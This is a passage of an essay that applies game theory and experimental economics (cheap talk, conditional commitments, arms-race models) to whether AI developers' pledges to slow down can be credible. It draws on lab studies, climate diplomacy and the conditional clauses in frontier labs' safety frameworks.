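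A developer that sends its message after choosing to race would do better to claim that it chose to slow. The rival then can't take both possible messages at face value, and talk no longer rules out any of the game's equilibria. Zultan (2013), in *Timing of Messages and the Aumann Conjecture*, found that a message sent after the action carries no information in any equilibrium.

Schlag and Vida assume a willingness to believe the promise, which Aumann denies is justified, so their result is less of a refutation of him than it may seem. Their model does show that this willingness is consistent with both players' incentives if the promise comes first. Baliga and Morris study senders with private information about their own payoffs and claim that a theory of credible talk needs such information, which Schlag and Vida dispute.

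An AI developer that has ordered chips, financed data centres and told investors how fast it will grow has already partly decided whether to slow down, so a promise about its current work resembles a message sent after the action. It may still be undecided about a training run two years away, and on Farrell's account a promise about that run is more believable.

### Aversion to lying

People may also keep promises because they dislike lying. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less, and to doubt one another's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. In Aumann's matrix, a racer gains only 1 point by deceiving its rival. If it dislikes lying more than it values that point, it would rather tell the truth, and its promise becomes self-signaling. Charness cites a model by Hurkens in which sending a message lowers the sender's payoff. The model implies that one-way talk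 leads both players to the better equilibrium if lying causes the sender even slight discomfort.

Institutions can strengthen people's aversion to lying. In *Coordination with communication under oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues asked players in a coordination game to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before they exchanged messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50 per cent, senders were more truthful, and receivers trusted them more.

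But a racer in the illustrative AI game gains 37.5 points from its rival's restraint, so its discomfort would have to be much greater. An organisation can also break a promise without anyone having lied. A chief executive may promise restraint sincerely and then change his mind, or the board may overrule him. Zultan's model treats the speaker and the person who later acts as two players, which may describe a company or a government better than an individual.

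### What happened when students played the game

Economists tested Aumann's argument in two experiments by paying students to play games like his. The actions are called "slow" and "race" here, but the players saw neutral labels.

Charness ran his sessions in Barcelona with 252 people. Each played ten rounds, with a new, anonymous partner chosen at random each time. If both players slowed down, each earned 90 pesetas, and if both raced, each earned 70. If only one raced, that player earned 80 and the other earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game. In most of the sessions with messages, one player in each pair first completed the sentence "I intend to play" by marking an action on a slip of paper, and then both players chose.

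Senders promised to slow in 95 per cent of cases and kept 94 per cent of those promises. Both players slowed in 86 per cent of all pairings, compared with 16 per cent in sessions without messages. The payoff from slowing alone made little difference, even though it raised the threshold belief from 2/3 to 7/8, probably because senders kept their promises often enough to pass every threshold.

Charness then tested Farrell's point about timing by making senders choose their action before writing their message, using the version in which slowing alone paid 10. With these payoffs, both players slowed in 38 per cent of pairings when the action came first, 88 per cent when the message came first and 13 per cent without messages.

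His tables also allow a more direct test of whether a promise reveals anything. Of the 85 choices to slow that senders made before writing, a promise to slow followed 84. Of the 95 choices to race, a promise to slow followed 63. A sender who had slowed was thus only about 1.5 times as likely to promise restraint as one who had raced, which would raise a receiver's belief from 50 per cent to about 60. (With Aumann's payoffs, a receiver who starts at 50 per cent needs a ratio of 7.)

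When the message came first, the ratio was almost the same, about 1.6. But senders slowed in 300 of 330 cases, compared with 85 of 180 when they chose first. Sending the message first seems to have worked mainly by changing what senders did, as Farrell's reply suggests, and hardly at all by showing which senders could be trusted.

The other experiment is much less encouraging. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had students at the University of Manchester play three games by computer, again for ten rounds and with a different partner each time. In the sessions with messages, both players announced an intention at the same time before choosing. A player always earned 1,000 points if both slowed and 0 for slowing alone. The games differed in how many points a player earned by racing.

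| Racer's payoff if the partner slows | Racer's payoff if the partner races | Pairs in which both promised to slow | Of those, pairs in which both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 148 of 200 | 137 (93%) |
| 900 | 700 | 130 of 200 | 32 (25%) |
| 700 | 900 | 25 of 100 | 18 (72%) |

In the first game, a racer doesn't care what its partner does, so it gains nothing by deceiving it. The second game has Aumann's structure and his threshold of 7/8. Without messages, behaviour was similar in the two games, with both players slowing down 2 per cent of the time in the first and 5.5 per cent in the second. Messages raised these figures to 70 per cent in the first game but only 18.5 per cent in the second. Given how the others behaved in the second game, the most profitable strategy was to promise restraint and then race regardless of what the partner had promised, which is the temptation Aumann's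 argument predicts.

The third game has the same structure as the matrix with a 6. Players kept most of their agreements to slow, but only about half of all announcements were promises to slow, and players settled on mutual racing. Racing together paid 900, so trying for 1,000 was hardly worth the risk. Clark and colleagues estimate that promising to slow would have paid better only if mutual racing had been worth less than about 850. A promise can therefore be believable but of little use because few players want to make it.

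Clark and colleagues' players also spoke before they acted, so timing alone can't explain why Charness's players cooperated so much more. Payoffs don't explain it either, because when Charness used the payoffs of the second game with his own one-way written messages, both players slowed in 84 per cent of pairings. He suggests that simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one-way promises, that handwritten messages may carry more weight than messages on a screen, or that students in the two cities may have expected different things of each other.

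### What the experiments can show about companies and states

We can learn little about AI from the success rates themselves, since two similar experiments with students produced such different ones. The comparisons within each experiment are more informative. Charness's results refute the claim that people always ignore a self-serving promise, and the Manchester results show that a self-committing promise isn't always enough. Players in the Manchester experiment also broke far more agreements once a racer could gain from its partner's restraint, and AI companies appear to be in that situation.

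In Charness's stag hunt, a student who raced gained 10 pesetas, or about 7 US cents, if their partner slowed. AI companies and states have far more to gain from deception, though also far more to lose from a mutual race. In his prisoner's dilemma, racing against a slow partner paid only 30 pesetas more than slowing with them, yet most senders broke their promises, so about 20 cents was enough to outweigh their dislike of lying. The students also knew each other's payoffs, whereas a developer has to guess whether its rival's payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

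Other differences might make promises more effective outside the laboratory. The students were strangers who could not build a reputation, while heads of AI companies and governments deal with one another repeatedly. Charness expects reputation to help, and Schlag and Vida think willingness to believe others is most natural among people who know each other. But familiarity could make trust harder if the parties remember broken promises.

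Small groups can develop very different habits under the same rules. In the sessions where senders chose before they spoke, Charness divided the students into six groups of six, and each player met only others from the same group. In two groups nearly everyone slowed, two soon settled into racing, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. All six groups had the same payoffs and order of moves, so an observer could not have used either to predict which groups would keep their promises.

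## What the condition "if rivals do" adds

The students in these experiments made unconditional promises. AI companies usually pledge to slow down only if their rivals do too. This condition changes both the risk the speaker takes and what a listener can learn from the pledge.

### Protection against slowing alone

In Aumann's matrix, a developer facing a racing rival gets 0 if it slows and 7 if it races. The condition limits this loss. Suppose a developer slows down only while its rival does, and goes back to racing once it notices that the rival is racing. If it has suffered a share *d* of the 7-point loss by then, its payoff against a racing rival is 7 − 7*d*. With *p* again standing for the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worthwhile if

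9*p* + (7 − 7*d*)(1 − *p*) ≥ 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* ≥ 7*d*/(1 + 7*d*)

A developer that notices a rival's defection only when the damage is complete (*d* = 1) still has to be 87.5 per cent sure of its rival, the old threshold of 7/8, but one that notices after a tenth of the damage needs to be only 41 per cent sure. An honest developer therefore has good reason to insist on the condition, so including it isn't evidence of bad faith.

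A rival that reacts quickly also makes racing less attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10 for racing alone, 9 for mutual slowing and 7 for mutual racing, a racer whose rival soon resumes racing keeps only a share *d* of the 3 points it would gain over mutual racing. It gets 7 + 3*d*, which is less than 9 if *d* is below 2/3, so restraint can be stable. A quick reaction doesn't deter racing if a short lead is enough to win for good, because *d* is then close to 1.

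### What an insincere pledge costs

Suppose a developer intends to race whatever its rivals do. If it promised unconditionally to slow down, its conduct would soon expose it, and it would lose an amount *L* in customers' trust, staff, regulators' goodwill or perhaps fines. If it promises to slow down only if its rivals do, it loses *L* only when they slow down and it keeps racing. Their slowing down is the pledge's trigger, the event that turns the pledge into an obligation. If the trigger has probability *q*, the expected loss from the false pledge is *qL*.

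If *L* is 40 points, a false unconditional promise leads to a loss of 40 points. The expected loss from a false conditional pledge is 20 points if the trigger has an even chance of occurring, and 0.8 points if the chance is 2 per cent.

The developer may also gain from the pledge whatever its rivals do, through praise, easier recruitment or a milder law, for example. If these benefits are worth 2 points, they alone make lying worthwhile whenever *q* is below 5 per cent. Persuading rivals to slow is worth more. In the illustrative stag hunt, a racer gains 37.5 points when its rival slows, so a developer whose false pledge raises *q* from zero to 10 per cent gains another 3.75 points and loses 4. With the 2 points from the other benefits, lying still leaves it 1.75 points better off.

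A pledge whose condition is almost impossible to meet is very unlikely to restrict the developer that makes it, so a developer that plans to race will make it as readily as one that plans to slow down. A rival that hears the pledge should hardly change its estimate of *p*.

A low *q* doesn't weaken the penalty once the trigger has occurred. In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, racing against a slow rival yields 53 and slowing yields 42.5, so a developer will keep its pledge if the loss from breaking it, *L*, is more than 10.5. Rivals who are sure that *L* is this large needn't care whether the pledge was sincere, but a chief executive's remark to a journalist is weak evidence of its size.

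The value of *q* also depends on how seriously rivals take the pledge, and whichever view they take tends to be self-confirming. If they dismiss the pledge, they keep racing, so the trigger stays improbable and making the pledge carries as little risk as they assumed. If they take it seriously, more of them slow down, and pledging insincerely becomes riskier.

### Which rivals have to slow down

The probability that every rival slows down falls quickly as the number of rivals grows. If five rivals each independently slow down with probability 0.8, the probability that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The table compares this trigger with easier ones. Its last column describes a group with one reluctant member.

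| Trigger | All five slow with probability 0.8 | Four slow with probability 0.95, one with 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All five rivals slow | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| At least four slow | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| At least three slow | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| One named rival slows | 0.80 | 0.95 or 0.10 |

Assuming independence is again probably too pessimistic, since a frightening accident might persuade everyone at once and bring the 0.33 closer to 0.8.

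A developer's choice of trigger can be evidence of its sincerity. In the group with a reluctant member, a liar with *L* at 40 risks about 3 points by requiring everyone to slow down, 4 by naming the reluctant rival, and 33 by accepting any four. A developer that accepts any four therefore takes a much larger risk if it is lying. But one that requires everyone to slow down isn't necessarily lying, because a single rival left out might win the race.

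States drafting a treaty face the same choice. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, which has not yet happened. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that together produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States.

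A weighted quorum like Kyoto's suits climate policy because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. If countries with a tenth of emissions stay out, they undo only part of the others' cuts. But an AI developer with a tenth of the industry's computing power might overtake the others and capture all the gains if they slowed down. A quorum for AI would therefore have to include every developer close enough to the frontier to do this. A pledge that names one rival is the easiest to check, but the two parties still have to worry about everyone else.

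### How a spoken condition fails

Two developers can each pledge "we will slow down if you do" and both keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) points out that if both players in a prisoner's dilemma commit to matching each other, their commitments are consistent with both cooperating or both defecting. If both defect, each developer is waiting for the other, and neither incurs *L* because neither has broken its pledge. To slow down, they need a common starting date, or one of them has to go first.

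Some pairs of conditions have no consistent outcome. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers that both advertise a price of 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50 dollars. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Two governments would be in the same position if each promised to slow down provided it kept a six-month lead over the other. Both could make the promise sincerely, but they could never both be bound by it, because only one can be ahead.

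The condition may also be too vague for anyone to apply. "Slow" might mean smaller training runs, fewer of them, later releases, or a lower rate of improvement on some test. A company that postpones a release while it trains the next model has slowed down if the measure is release dates, but might not have if the measure is training runs.

Vagueness lowers *L* as well as *q*. If observers can't agree that the rivals slowed down, they can't agree that the pledger broke its word, so the pledger loses less by racing. The problem is worse when the pledger decides whether its rivals have done enough, since it can always find a reason to say they haven't.

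Measuring restraint against a company's own plans would be no better, because only the company knows what it had planned, and it can announce an ambitious schedule to cut back later. Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017), in *Global Carbon Pricing*, describe a similar problem in climate diplomacy. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009, China pledged emissions equal to what forecasters had expected anyway, and India's pledge was even weaker.

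A usable condition might read: "We will not start any training run above a stated size before 1 January if these three companies announce the same limit by 1 October and this auditor confirms that they are observing it." None of the autumn 2026 statements described so far comes close to that.

### The European Union's offer

The best-documented conditional pledge by a major power comes from climate policy. In March 2007, the European Union's leaders committed to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to make that 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU never raised its 2020 target to 30 per cent.

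Nobody had agreed how to measure "comparable" or "adequately", and the EU itself would decide whether others had done enough. The offered cut was also small, at 10 per cent of the EU's 1990 emissions, or about 1 per cent of the world's annual total by 2010. This gave the United States or China little reason to make expensive policy changes. Underdal and colleagues (2012), in *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, studied whether such an offer could persuade other major emitters to cut emissions, partly by estimating how one actor's cuts change the others' costs. A single case can't show whether a clearer or larger offer would have succeeded, because governments had many other reasons to resist deep cuts.

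*Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) provides some limited experimental evidence. In its laboratory study, one leader and three followers contributed to a common project. The leader's conditional promise could raise contributions if it was credible, or if carrying it out made a substantial difference to the followers. Both effects were significant only when the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains. This is discouraging for the company leading the AI race. If everyone slows down by the same amount, that company keeps its lead, so its rivals may see even a credible offer as a way to keep them behind.

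The audience for a pledge includes voters abroad as well as governments. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten countries with high emissions, in which only unconditional pledges by one government increased public support for ambitious policy in other countries. The experiments measured opinion rather than government action, but they suggest that the EU's firm pledge of 20 per cent may have persuaded people abroad more than its conditional offer of 30 per cent.

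### Conditions that take effect by themselves

A binding condition removes the second decision, because once the pledger signs, it has to act if others meet the condition. The simplest example is an assurance contract, in which each person agrees to contribute only if enough others do. Many crowdfunding sites work this way and charge nobody unless the project reaches its target.

Economists have tested a similar arrangement, the provision point mechanism, in which a project goes ahead only if contributions reach a set threshold. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) cites experiments in which this mechanism raised more than ordinary voluntary giving. But contributions may achieve nothing if the organiser sets the threshold too high.

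Kalai and colleagues show how much such devices could do in theory. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce hires either a tough lawyer or a flexible one, and a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The same idea works for two developers in the prisoner's dilemma above. Suppose each can hand its decision to an agent whose instructions nobody can change. A "matching" agent slows down if the rival has also appointed a matching agent, and races otherwise. The table gives the developer's own payoff.

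| Developer's choice | Rival appoints a matching agent | Rival slows whatever happens | Rival races whatever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoints a matching agent | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Slows whatever happens | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Races whatever happens | 7 | 10 | 7 |

Appointing the agent is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both when the rival does the same. Two developers that appoint matching agents each get a payoff of 9, in a game where talk alone achieves nothing. Neither has to wait for the other to act first, because each agent responds to the other agent's instructions rather than its actions.

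Their theorem generalises this to every two-player game with a finite number of actions. With a rich enough set of devices, the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. They say the result extends to more players if those who punish a defector can coordinate. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* later extends it to players with private information.

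But the theorem doesn't predict cooperation, because it is also an equilibrium for both developers to race whatever happens. Neither gains by appointing an agent alone. Someone has to propose a contract and get the other side to sign the same one, and Kalai and colleagues think cheap talk works well for this. Talk is much safer for choosing a contract than for replacing one, because a developer that signs after hearing a false promise loses nothing. The contract binds it only if the other party signs too.

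### The binary conditional contribution mechanism

Reischmann tested a device of this kind on 195 people, mostly students, in Heidelberg. They played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. Each round, every player had 10 points to keep or put into a common project, and each contribution paid 6 points to each of the five players. If everyone contributed, each earned 30, and if nobody did, each kept 10. Whatever the others did, a player earned more by keeping her points. If the other four contributed, for example, she earned 34 by keeping hers and 30 by contributing.

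In the conditional version, each player either refused to contribute or stated how many of the other four had to contribute before she would, from none to all. The computer then found the largest group whose conditions could all be met at once and collected their points. If all five players required four others, their conditions would be met whether everyone contributed or nobody did, and the computer would have everyone contribute. This rule solves the problem of the two developers who wait for each other.

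Contributions started at similar levels with and without conditional offers, but in the last ten rounds, players who could make such offers contributed 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for players who could only give or refuse. In another version, each player had a one-in-five chance of getting no benefit from the project, and nobody knew the others' situation. Those who stood to benefit contributed 81 per cent of the time with conditional offers and 53 per cent without. Cooperation was more fragile in this version, and in some groups it broke down completely near the end when players tried to free-ride.

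Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, attribute the success to the risk-free messages the mechanism offers players. A player who offers to contribute only if all four others do can never end up contributing alone. They prove that if players adjust towards better replies and use only messages that can't be exploited, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The stable outcomes in the laboratory fitted this prediction, although in Reischmann's earlier paper only about half of the messages met both requirements of the theory.

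Requiring everyone to join also has an advantage, as the payoffs show. If four players insist on unanimity, the fifth earns 30 by joining and 10 by refusing, because the agreement depends on her. If they accept four contributors, she earns 34 by refusing, so she has a reason to free-ride. In AI, each rival may also be more likely to join under a stricter condition, so the 0.33 in the earlier table could be too pessimistic. Unanimity still gives a veto to any party that has nothing to gain.

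### What has to be enforceable

In Heidelberg, the computer moved the points and no player could take them back. Developers and states would need a substitute for that computer. Outsiders have to be able to read the pledge's exact terms, someone has to establish whether others have met them, and the pledger must be unable to withdraw when its turn comes. Kalai and colleagues want the newspaper "or some other legal entity" to check that the retailers' advertisements lead to definite prices. They describe their devices as mathematical constructs and don't claim that they are practical.

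For states, domestic law is one possible substitute. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose that each country pass a law stating what it will do if others do enough. Together, the laws would bind every country to the largest set of emissions cuts that satisfies all the conditions. They modelled this proposal on the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states will give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined.

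In an example from Heitzig and colleagues, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to ten gigatonnes of its own. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut eight if the world total reaches 30. The four offers add up to 34, so all of them become binding without a treaty. If D then repealed its law, the total would drop to 26, B and C would no longer have to cut, and A would have nothing left to match. They suggest smoother conditions, under which one country's retreat would reduce the others' duties without cancelling them.

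They also prefer conditions based on world totals to conditions based on named countries, because totals are simpler and can be met in more ways. A total works less well in a race, where one developer's advance can matter more than the average.

The evidence for the scheme is limited. In a simple computer simulation, learning agents did better with the mechanism than without negotiations but did not reach the best equilibria, and results from a more realistic climate model were mixed. The simulations also assumed that everyone complied. Heitzig and colleagues accept that if the laws don't bind governments firmly enough, countries will need monitoring and sanctions, as with any treaty. They also note that a country that already acts unconditionally has less to offer. A developer that slows down first would likewise have less to bargain with.

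Companies could use contracts instead of laws, if competition law allows them to agree on the pace of their work. A court can enforce a contract only if it can tell what the parties owe each other, so the companies would again need a way to measure slowing down.

*Price Carbon—I Will If You Will* (MacKay and three co-authors, 2015; reprinted in *Global Carbon Pricing*) illustrates the same problem with a game. Ten selfish players have 10 dollars each and can put money into a common pot. A referee doubles the pot and shares it equally, so each dollar returns only 20 cents to the player who gave it. If the referee holds each player to her own pledge, the selfish choice is to pledge nothing. But if everyone has to contribute only as much as the lowest pledge, a player can pledge all 10 dollars without risk, and all ten end up with 20 dollars each.

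The referee enforces pledges in both games, so enforcement alone isn't enough. MacKay and colleagues compare enforcing individually chosen pledges to letting drivers choose their own speed limits, which would leave the police with nothing useful to enforce. The common rule works only if the players can express their pledges in the same unit. Negotiators at Kyoto considered at least ten formulas for sharing out emission cuts, agreed on none, and let each country submit its own number. MacKay and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum price for carbon, which each country could charge through taxes or tradable permits while keeping the revenue.

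The game is easier than real diplomacy because all ten players want the same thing. If one player pledges nothing, everyone's contribution falls to zero. The proposal avoids this by letting a large majority set the carbon price for a "coalition of the willing" and by paying poorer countries to join. AI developers have no obvious equivalent of the carbon price. They could count the computing power used in training, but a developer with better algorithms can build a more capable model with the same amount.

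### Conditions that permit less caution

AI companies have also published the opposite kind of condition, under which they may become less careful if a rival is careless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it requires. When OpenAI announced this version in April 2025, it said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, admit the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

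A pledge to slow down "if you do" and a policy of staying careful "unless you stop" permit the same two outcomes, but they have different defaults. A developer that can't tell what its rivals are doing races under the pledge and keeps its safeguards under the policy. A single rival without comparable safeguards is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause. If each of five rivals independently keeps comparable safeguards with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one does not is 0.67, and that chance rises with each additional rival.

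Such a clause might discourage carelessness. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price, which leaves competitors little to gain by cutting their own. A developer that expects OpenAI to follow might similarly see less advantage in dropping a safeguard. But OpenAI says only that it "may" follow, which makes its response hard to predict. The clause can also spread carelessness if several companies have one, because the first to relax its safeguards gives the others permission to do the same, and each that follows makes it harder for the rest to hold out. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would slow this spread, provided OpenAI judges its own safeguards fairly.

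The April 2025 version appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI still linked to the 2025 announcement when it classified a new model in *Path to Astra*. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep the clause.

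Other companies have reserved similar freedoms. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition is easier to meet than OpenAI's, because rivals need only fail to adopt such protocols, not release anything dangerous. Anthropic's October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed weaker safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. (The February 2026 revision made pausing depend on having a significant lead.) OpenAI's clause requires a release, which outsiders can usually see, but under its 2024 wording Anthropic could have acted on its own estimate of what a rival was about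 to build.

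## Private information about motives, danger and who is ahead

A developer that estimates what its rival is about to build, as Anthropic's 2024 clause allowed, is guessing at something only the rival knows. Before anyone acts, the developer also can't see how much the rival values winning or how dangerous the rival thinks racing is. Any of these three unknowns can determine whether the rival would keep a pledge to slow down.

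### How each one affects willingness to slow

In the illustrative stag hunt, the prize is worth 100 and the risk of catastrophe is 25 per cent if only one developer races. A developer whose rival slows expects a payoff of 42.5 from slowing and 35 from racing. It would do better by racing if it valued winning at more than 160, or if it believed the risk from a lone racer was only 15 per cent, as in the prisoner's dilemma version of the model.

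Suppose that one developer is ahead and would win 80 per cent of the time at equal pace. Between equals, racing while its rival slows raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, which multiplies its odds by four. The same fourfold increase in odds raises the leader's chance from 80 to 94 per cent and the laggard's from 20 to 50. If its rival slows, the leader expects 71 from slowing and 45.5 from racing, so it has a strong reason to slow too. If the leader slows, the laggard expects 14 from slowing and 12.5 from racing, and it would race if it put the danger at 23 per cent instead of 25.

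Some experimental evidence also suggests that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind were more inclined to make unsafe moves, which brought faster progress and more immediate pay but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about a danger that everyone shares. By contrast, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of states, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up.

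When officials race to develop AI, a rival can't tell whether they are ambitious, desperate or simply optimistic about safety. Rendall and colleagues think that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. New evidence of danger might have little effect on officials who already accept that risk, but it might change the minds of those who are racing because they think the risk is low.

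### How much a pledge reveals

Suppose that half of all developers are sincere and always pledge to slow down. The other half mean to race, and each of them makes the same pledge with probability *s*. Of 100 developers, 50 sincere ones and 50*s* racers then make the pledge, so the probability that a developer that has pledged is sincere is

50/(50 + 50*s*) = 1/(1 + *s*)

| Probability that a racer pledges (*s*) | Rival's belief after hearing a pledge |
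|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1/7 | 87.5% |
| 1/2 | 67% |
| 1 | 50% |

With Aumann's payoffs, the rival slows down only if it puts the probability that the developer is sincere at 7/8 or higher. If it starts at one half, the pledge works only if at most one racer in seven makes it. If every racer makes it, the rival's belief doesn't change. When developers have a better reputation, the pledge works even if a larger share of racers make it. If 80 per cent of developers are sincere, that share can be as high as four in seven.

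But racers choose *s* themselves. As Aumann argued, they too gain when a rival slows down, so if pledges worked, every racer would make one, and the belief would fall back to one half. *s* can therefore stay below 1/7 only if something makes the pledge unattractive to racers.

### Why talk by one side fails

Sandeep Baliga and Stephen Morris reach a similar result in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (2002). In their example, two firms each decide whether to invest in a new technology. Investing brings in 100 if the other firm also invests and nothing otherwise, and it costs an ordinary firm 90. The second firm is known to be ordinary, but the first has a one-in-five chance of facing a cost of 110, in which case it will never invest. Investing is like slowing down AI development, and the high-cost firm is like a developer that will race whatever happens.

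Without talk, the second firm can expect at best 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 from investing. It doesn't invest, and neither does the first. Now let the first firm announce its cost. Whether this helps depends on how one firm's investment affects the other:

- If it costs the other firm 1, a high-cost firm doesn't want its partner to invest and admits its cost. Two ordinary firms can then invest safely, and each earns 9.
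- If it brings the other firm 1, a high-cost firm wants its partner to invest anyway and claims to be ordinary. The announcement conveys nothing, so nobody invests, although mutual investment would now earn two ordinary firms 11 each.

A benefit of one point to the high-cost firm is therefore enough to make talk useless, and only that firm's benefit matters. An AI developer that intends to race gains far more than one point from a rival's restraint. In the stag hunt, for example, the gain is 37.5 points.

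Baliga and Morris prove a more general version for a speaker with private information and a listener with two possible actions. If every type of speaker prefers the same action from the listener, whatever the speaker plans to do, talk has no effect in any equilibrium. If talk did have an effect, some message would make the preferred action more likely, and every type would send it. The argument resembles Aumann's but doesn't depend on a separate theory of which promises people ought to believe.

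The result is difficult to extend. Baliga and Morris found an example with three possible actions for the listener in which talk does convey information, though they call such communication very fragile. Talk can also be informative when both sides have private information and both speak. In *Cheap Talk and Co-ordination with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Morris (1998) had claimed more broadly that talk cannot help players with preferences of this kind. They concede in a footnote to the 2002 paper that one of the earlier propositions was false as stated, because two-way talk provides a counterexample.

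### How a small fear becomes a certain arms race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two-way talk between states. Two states decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons, and neither knows how costly the other would find it. The cost can be financial, political or moral. If neither arms, both get 0. A state that arms bears its own cost, and also makes a small gain if the other has not armed. If only one state arms, the other suffers a large loss.

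A numerical example shows how fear spreads. Suppose arming places a burden on each state of between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Before subtracting that burden, a state gains 5 if it alone arms, and it loses 120 if it alone stays unarmed. Only a state with a burden below 5 would arm whatever its rival did, so the chance of facing such a rival is 5 per cent. A state that expects its rival to arm with probability *p* does better to arm if its own burden is below 5(1 − *p*) + 120*p*. When *p* is 0.05, this threshold is about 11, so states with burdens between 5 and 11 arm in self-defence.

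Everyone can work this out, so the chance of meeting a state that will arm is really 11 per cent. At that level, states with costs up to 17 will arm, which raises the chance to 17 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives 25, 34, 44, 55, 69 and 84 per cent, and then every state arms. An arms race is the only equilibrium, even though 95 per cent of states would rather not arm if their rival didn't.

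The fear spreads to everyone if, for every cost *c*, the probability that the rival's cost is *c* or lower is at least *c* divided by the loss from being the only unarmed state. The fear can stop spreading if states with low costs are rare enough. For example, if 98 per cent of states had costs above 80, only 2 per cent would have costs of 80 or less. The condition requires at least 67 per cent, so mutual restraint would be possible. Baliga and Sjöström add that the spiral cannot occur if everybody knows one side's preferences.

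### Which states say what

Suppose that two states simultaneously announce "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to arm. Every state wants its rival not to arm, which gives it a reason to say "Dove", but Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which some states say "Hawk". In it, very tough states have the lowest cost of arming, fairly tough states have a slightly higher cost, and normal states have the highest. The fairly tough states say "Hawk", while the very tough and normal states say "Dove".

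| Announcements | What happens |
|---|---|
| Both say "Dove" | Normal states don't arm; very tough states do |
| Both say "Hawk" | Neither arms |
| One says "Dove", the other "Hawk" | Both arm |

A very tough state will arm anyway and wants its rival unarmed, so it pretends to be peaceful by saying "Dove". A normal state also says "Dove", because most rivals are normal and saying "Hawk" would lead to more arms races. A fairly tough state mainly wants to match its rival. It says "Hawk" because it then always learns what its rival will do, whereas if it said "Dove" it couldn't tell a normal rival from a very tough one.

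This helps the normal states because the fairly tough ones, which would have been the next to arm out of fear, have identified themselves. Once they are out of the group of doves, the spiral stops. In the model's solution for the numbers above, states with costs below 21 are very tough and those with costs above 36 are normal. Both states refrain from arming in 43 per cent of pairings, compared with none without talk. That figure rises to 63 per cent if the gain from arming alone is 1 instead of 5, and to 85 per cent if the gain is 0.1. As the gain approaches zero, so does the share of states that would arm regardless, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that the share of pairings in which both refrain then approaches 100 per cent.

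Some normal states are badly hurt by their trust. With a gain of 5, a very tough state arms against a normal one in 27 per cent of pairings. Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval agreement of 1935 as an example. Britain accepted a German fleet 35 per cent the size of its own, but Hitler did not intend to respect the limit. No equilibrium in their model can prevent such deception without making an arms race certain, because a state determined to arm will never admit it.

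### Which assumptions fit AI

In both papers every player wants its rival to hold back, so the different conclusions must come from other assumptions. Baliga and Morris derive their negative result for a case where only one side has private information and can speak. Baliga and Sjöström assume that both sides have private information and can speak, that some players mainly want to match their rival, and that committed racers are rare.

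AI developers have private information on every side, and several of them have spoken, though one after another rather than simultaneously. Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, and the heads of other American companies endorsed the idea afterwards. A fairly tough developer that has already heard "Dove" makes a race certain if it answers "Hawk". It does better to answer "Dove" and race anyway, since its rival may then slow down. Fairly tough developers would therefore no longer identify themselves by answering "Hawk", and an endorsement that follows another developer's pledge would reveal less than the model suggests.

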